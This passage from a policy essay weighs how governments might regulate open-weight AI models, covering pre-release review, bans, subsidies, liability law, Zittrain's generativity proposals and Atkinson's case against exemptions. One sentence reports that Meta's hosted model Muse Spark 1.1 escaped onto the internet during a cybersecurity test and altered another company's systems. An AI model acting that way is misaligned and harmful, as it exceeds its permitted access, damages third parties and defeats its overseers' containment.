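The Trump administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of new AI models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported in August that the programme apparently left out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. Officials had been suggesting restrictions on Chinese models, which they said were copied from American ones through distillation. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the government still had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

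MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the government to review them and ban any that fail. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test the new version less rigorously just because Meta was giving up control of it.

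This is a good argument for reviewing models before release. MacCarthy's case for enforcing a ban afterwards is weaker. He argues that people would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on an American company's servers, and the government could regulate both. Removing a model from the usual sites would deter many people, but volunteers copied Civitai's deleted models to other sites, and a small model can run without a cloud company. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and servers, and hopes that the United States and China will cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons.

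A government can also ban open releases indirectly, by requiring something their developers cannot do. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to certify that they could meet safety obligations after release, which is impossible when other people have the weights. California's later law on these models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, focuses on disclosure and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

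Requiring permission to publish weights would also raise free speech questions in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks a licensing system should include the constitutional protections anyway.

Other proposals would encourage open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported them and called for giving start-ups and academics better access to computing. Nobel and colleagues also cite a report that the EU was putting $56 million into open-source AI. Few outsiders can afford to train a large model, a problem that subsidies for computing address and permissive licences do not.

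A subsidy also gives a government influence before release, when a developer can still act on the conditions attached to it. The government could, for example, pay for computing only if the developer tests a version with the safeguards removed and publishes the results. Such a condition would not affect a company that did not need the money.

Chinese companies already supply most of the leading open-weight models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecommunications. The models are free, but customers come to depend on the services and equipment that Chinese companies can sell around them. If that is right, the United States could reduce the dependence by funding good open-weight models of its own, whereas a ban would leave American users with fewer alternatives and would not stop other countries from using Chinese models.

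China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly cover services that companies offer to the public inside China, such as a chatbot in Shanghai. They do much less to protect the refrigerator firm from someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 in another country.

### The person who causes the harm

Breaking into the refrigerator firm, committing fraud and making sexual images of children are crimes whether the offender uses GLM-5.3, a hosted model or no AI at all. Where existing criminal law does not cover a new harm, legislators can extend the law without regulating models. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

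Laws like these leave the Upper Sorbian teacher alone, and they do not depend on whether weights have copyright. But the police have to identify the offender, who may be anonymous or in another country, and by then the harm is done. A prison sentence does not remove a deepfake from the internet, and few offenders could pay for the damage from a large cyberattack. Punishment is even less adequate after someone has used a biological weapon.

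Accidents raise questions of civil liability. If the refrigerator firm's chat window gave a customer dangerous advice about a gas leak, the customer would probably claim against the firm first, since it chose the model, altered it and put it on the website. The firm might then try to blame the developer. Fault could be hard to establish, because the advice might come from the original training, the firm's fine-tuning or its instructions to the model.

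The EU's revised product liability directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses part of this problem. It counts software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model may therefore escape the liability that a company could face for releasing one as part of its business. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control can also become liable as its manufacturer.

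### Generativity or responsibility

In 2006, Zittrain made two legal proposals for keeping PCs and the internet open, and both deal with this division of blame. One, "Enabling Greater Opportunity for Direct Liability", would make it easier for victims to hold wrongdoers responsible, which would reduce the pressure on internet providers and software makers to police everybody. He wanted technology that made internet users easier to identify, and legal safeguards so that nobody could demand an identity without good cause.

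Zittrain's example was a person who shares a home wi-fi connection with the neighbours. If a neighbour uses it to send viruses, the owner may get the blame, and other owners will start locking their networks. If investigators can identify the neighbour, people can keep sharing their connections. He thought the music industry's lawsuits against file sharers were bad policy, but that they did less damage to the internet than redesigning it would have.

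He called the other proposal "Establishing a Choice Between Generativity and Responsibility". The law should encourage companies to keep their platforms open, to the extent that wrongdoers could be held directly liable. The more a company turned its product into a closed service, the more responsibility it should bear for making it work. If a TiVo recorder failed, TiVo should repair or replace it. If a PC crashed after its owner installed a mixture of programs, neither the hardware maker nor Microsoft was clearly at fault. But if Microsoft began choosing which programs could run, it should take more of the blame.

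Applied to AI, this would make Anthropic more responsible for Fable 5, which it still controls, than Z.ai is for a stranger's derivative of GLM-5.3. Zittrain also suggested using consumer protection law to stop companies from substantially changing a product through a supposedly routine update. Fable 5's customers might have welcomed such a rule when the model returned with stricter filters.

Zittrain has not applied these proposals to open weights, and they would be hard to apply there. He would give open platforms lighter responsibility only if wrongdoers themselves can be held liable, and people who run downloaded models are hard to identify. A host could verify the identities of people who upload models and disclose them only to a court, which would help against makers of abusive derivatives. Recording everyone who downloads a model would be far more intrusive, and it would still miss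 people who get copies from someone else.

His examples also concern a customer whose own product stops working. PC owners accepted the risk of a crash in return for being able to install whatever they liked. A woman whose classmate makes a deepfake of her never agreed to such a trade. Reducing the developer's responsibility to her because it gave its users more freedom would leave her to bear the harm for other people's benefit.

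Taken too literally, the proposal could even reward carelessness. If publishing a model's weights reduced liability, a company worried about lawsuits over a hosted model with dangerous hacking abilities could limit its legal risk by releasing the weights. It would then lose the controls it had used to protect other people from the model.

The proposal works better if responsibility depends on the control a developer had when it made each decision. Z.ai chose GLM-5.3's training data, tests and release date, so the law could hold it responsible for those choices, but it did not choose what a criminal did with a derivative six months later. A court could ask whether the developer had tested for a danger it should have expected, without making it pay for every later misuse. This approach goes beyond what Zittrain wrote but keeps his idea that a company's duties should follow from how it designs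 its technology.

### Should open models get an exemption?

The Commission defends its exemption for open-source models by arguing that they support research and already provide some transparency. Outsiders can study the weights without asking the developer for documents. The paperwork is also a greater burden for a university than for a company like Amazon, though both have the same right to publish a model.

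Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, rejects special treatment for open models. He was previously a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and he supports openness for research. But he argues that releasing a model is not the same as doing research, and that companies such as Meta also release models to win goodwill and get free improvements from outsiders. If a company breaks copyright or privacy law while making a model, publishing the weights does not undo the violation and can make it worse, because every download may distribute the material again and nobody can delete all the copies.

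He would exempt only developers that meet four conditions:

1. The developer is a non-profit organisation.
2. Its main purpose is scientific research.
3. It releases everything for non-commercial use, under a licence that requires others to share on the same terms.
4. Only verified researchers can get access.

Other developers could apply to a democratic body for an exemption. He would also make model hosts require proper documentation, give uploaders a chance to correct faulty licences, and remove models whose uploaders did not comply.

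Atkinson's argument is persuasive where openness makes harm to other people permanent. It is weaker against the EU's exemption, which does not apply to models with systemic risk and still requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption mostly spares developers paperwork, but the refrigerator firm might have learned from that paperwork what its model was bad at.

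Atkinson's four conditions would exclude many of the people who make open-weight models generative. The biologists at Yale could probably still have obtained GPT-2, but the refrigerator firm could not obtain a model released under these conditions, and neither could the Upper Sorbian teacher unless somebody accepted her as a researcher. Atkinson acknowledges that his approach could make developing open models prohibitively expensive. He thinks supporters of open models should first provide concrete evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks.

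Zittrain's theory explains why this evidence is hard to provide in advance: some benefits, like GPT-2's use in cell biology, come from ideas people have only after a model's release. But a developer could defend almost any release by promising benefits that nobody can yet name. That promise is more convincing for a small language model, whose worst uses are limited, than for one that can break into company networks. The EU's rules roughly draw this distinction by withdrawing the exemption from the most capable models.
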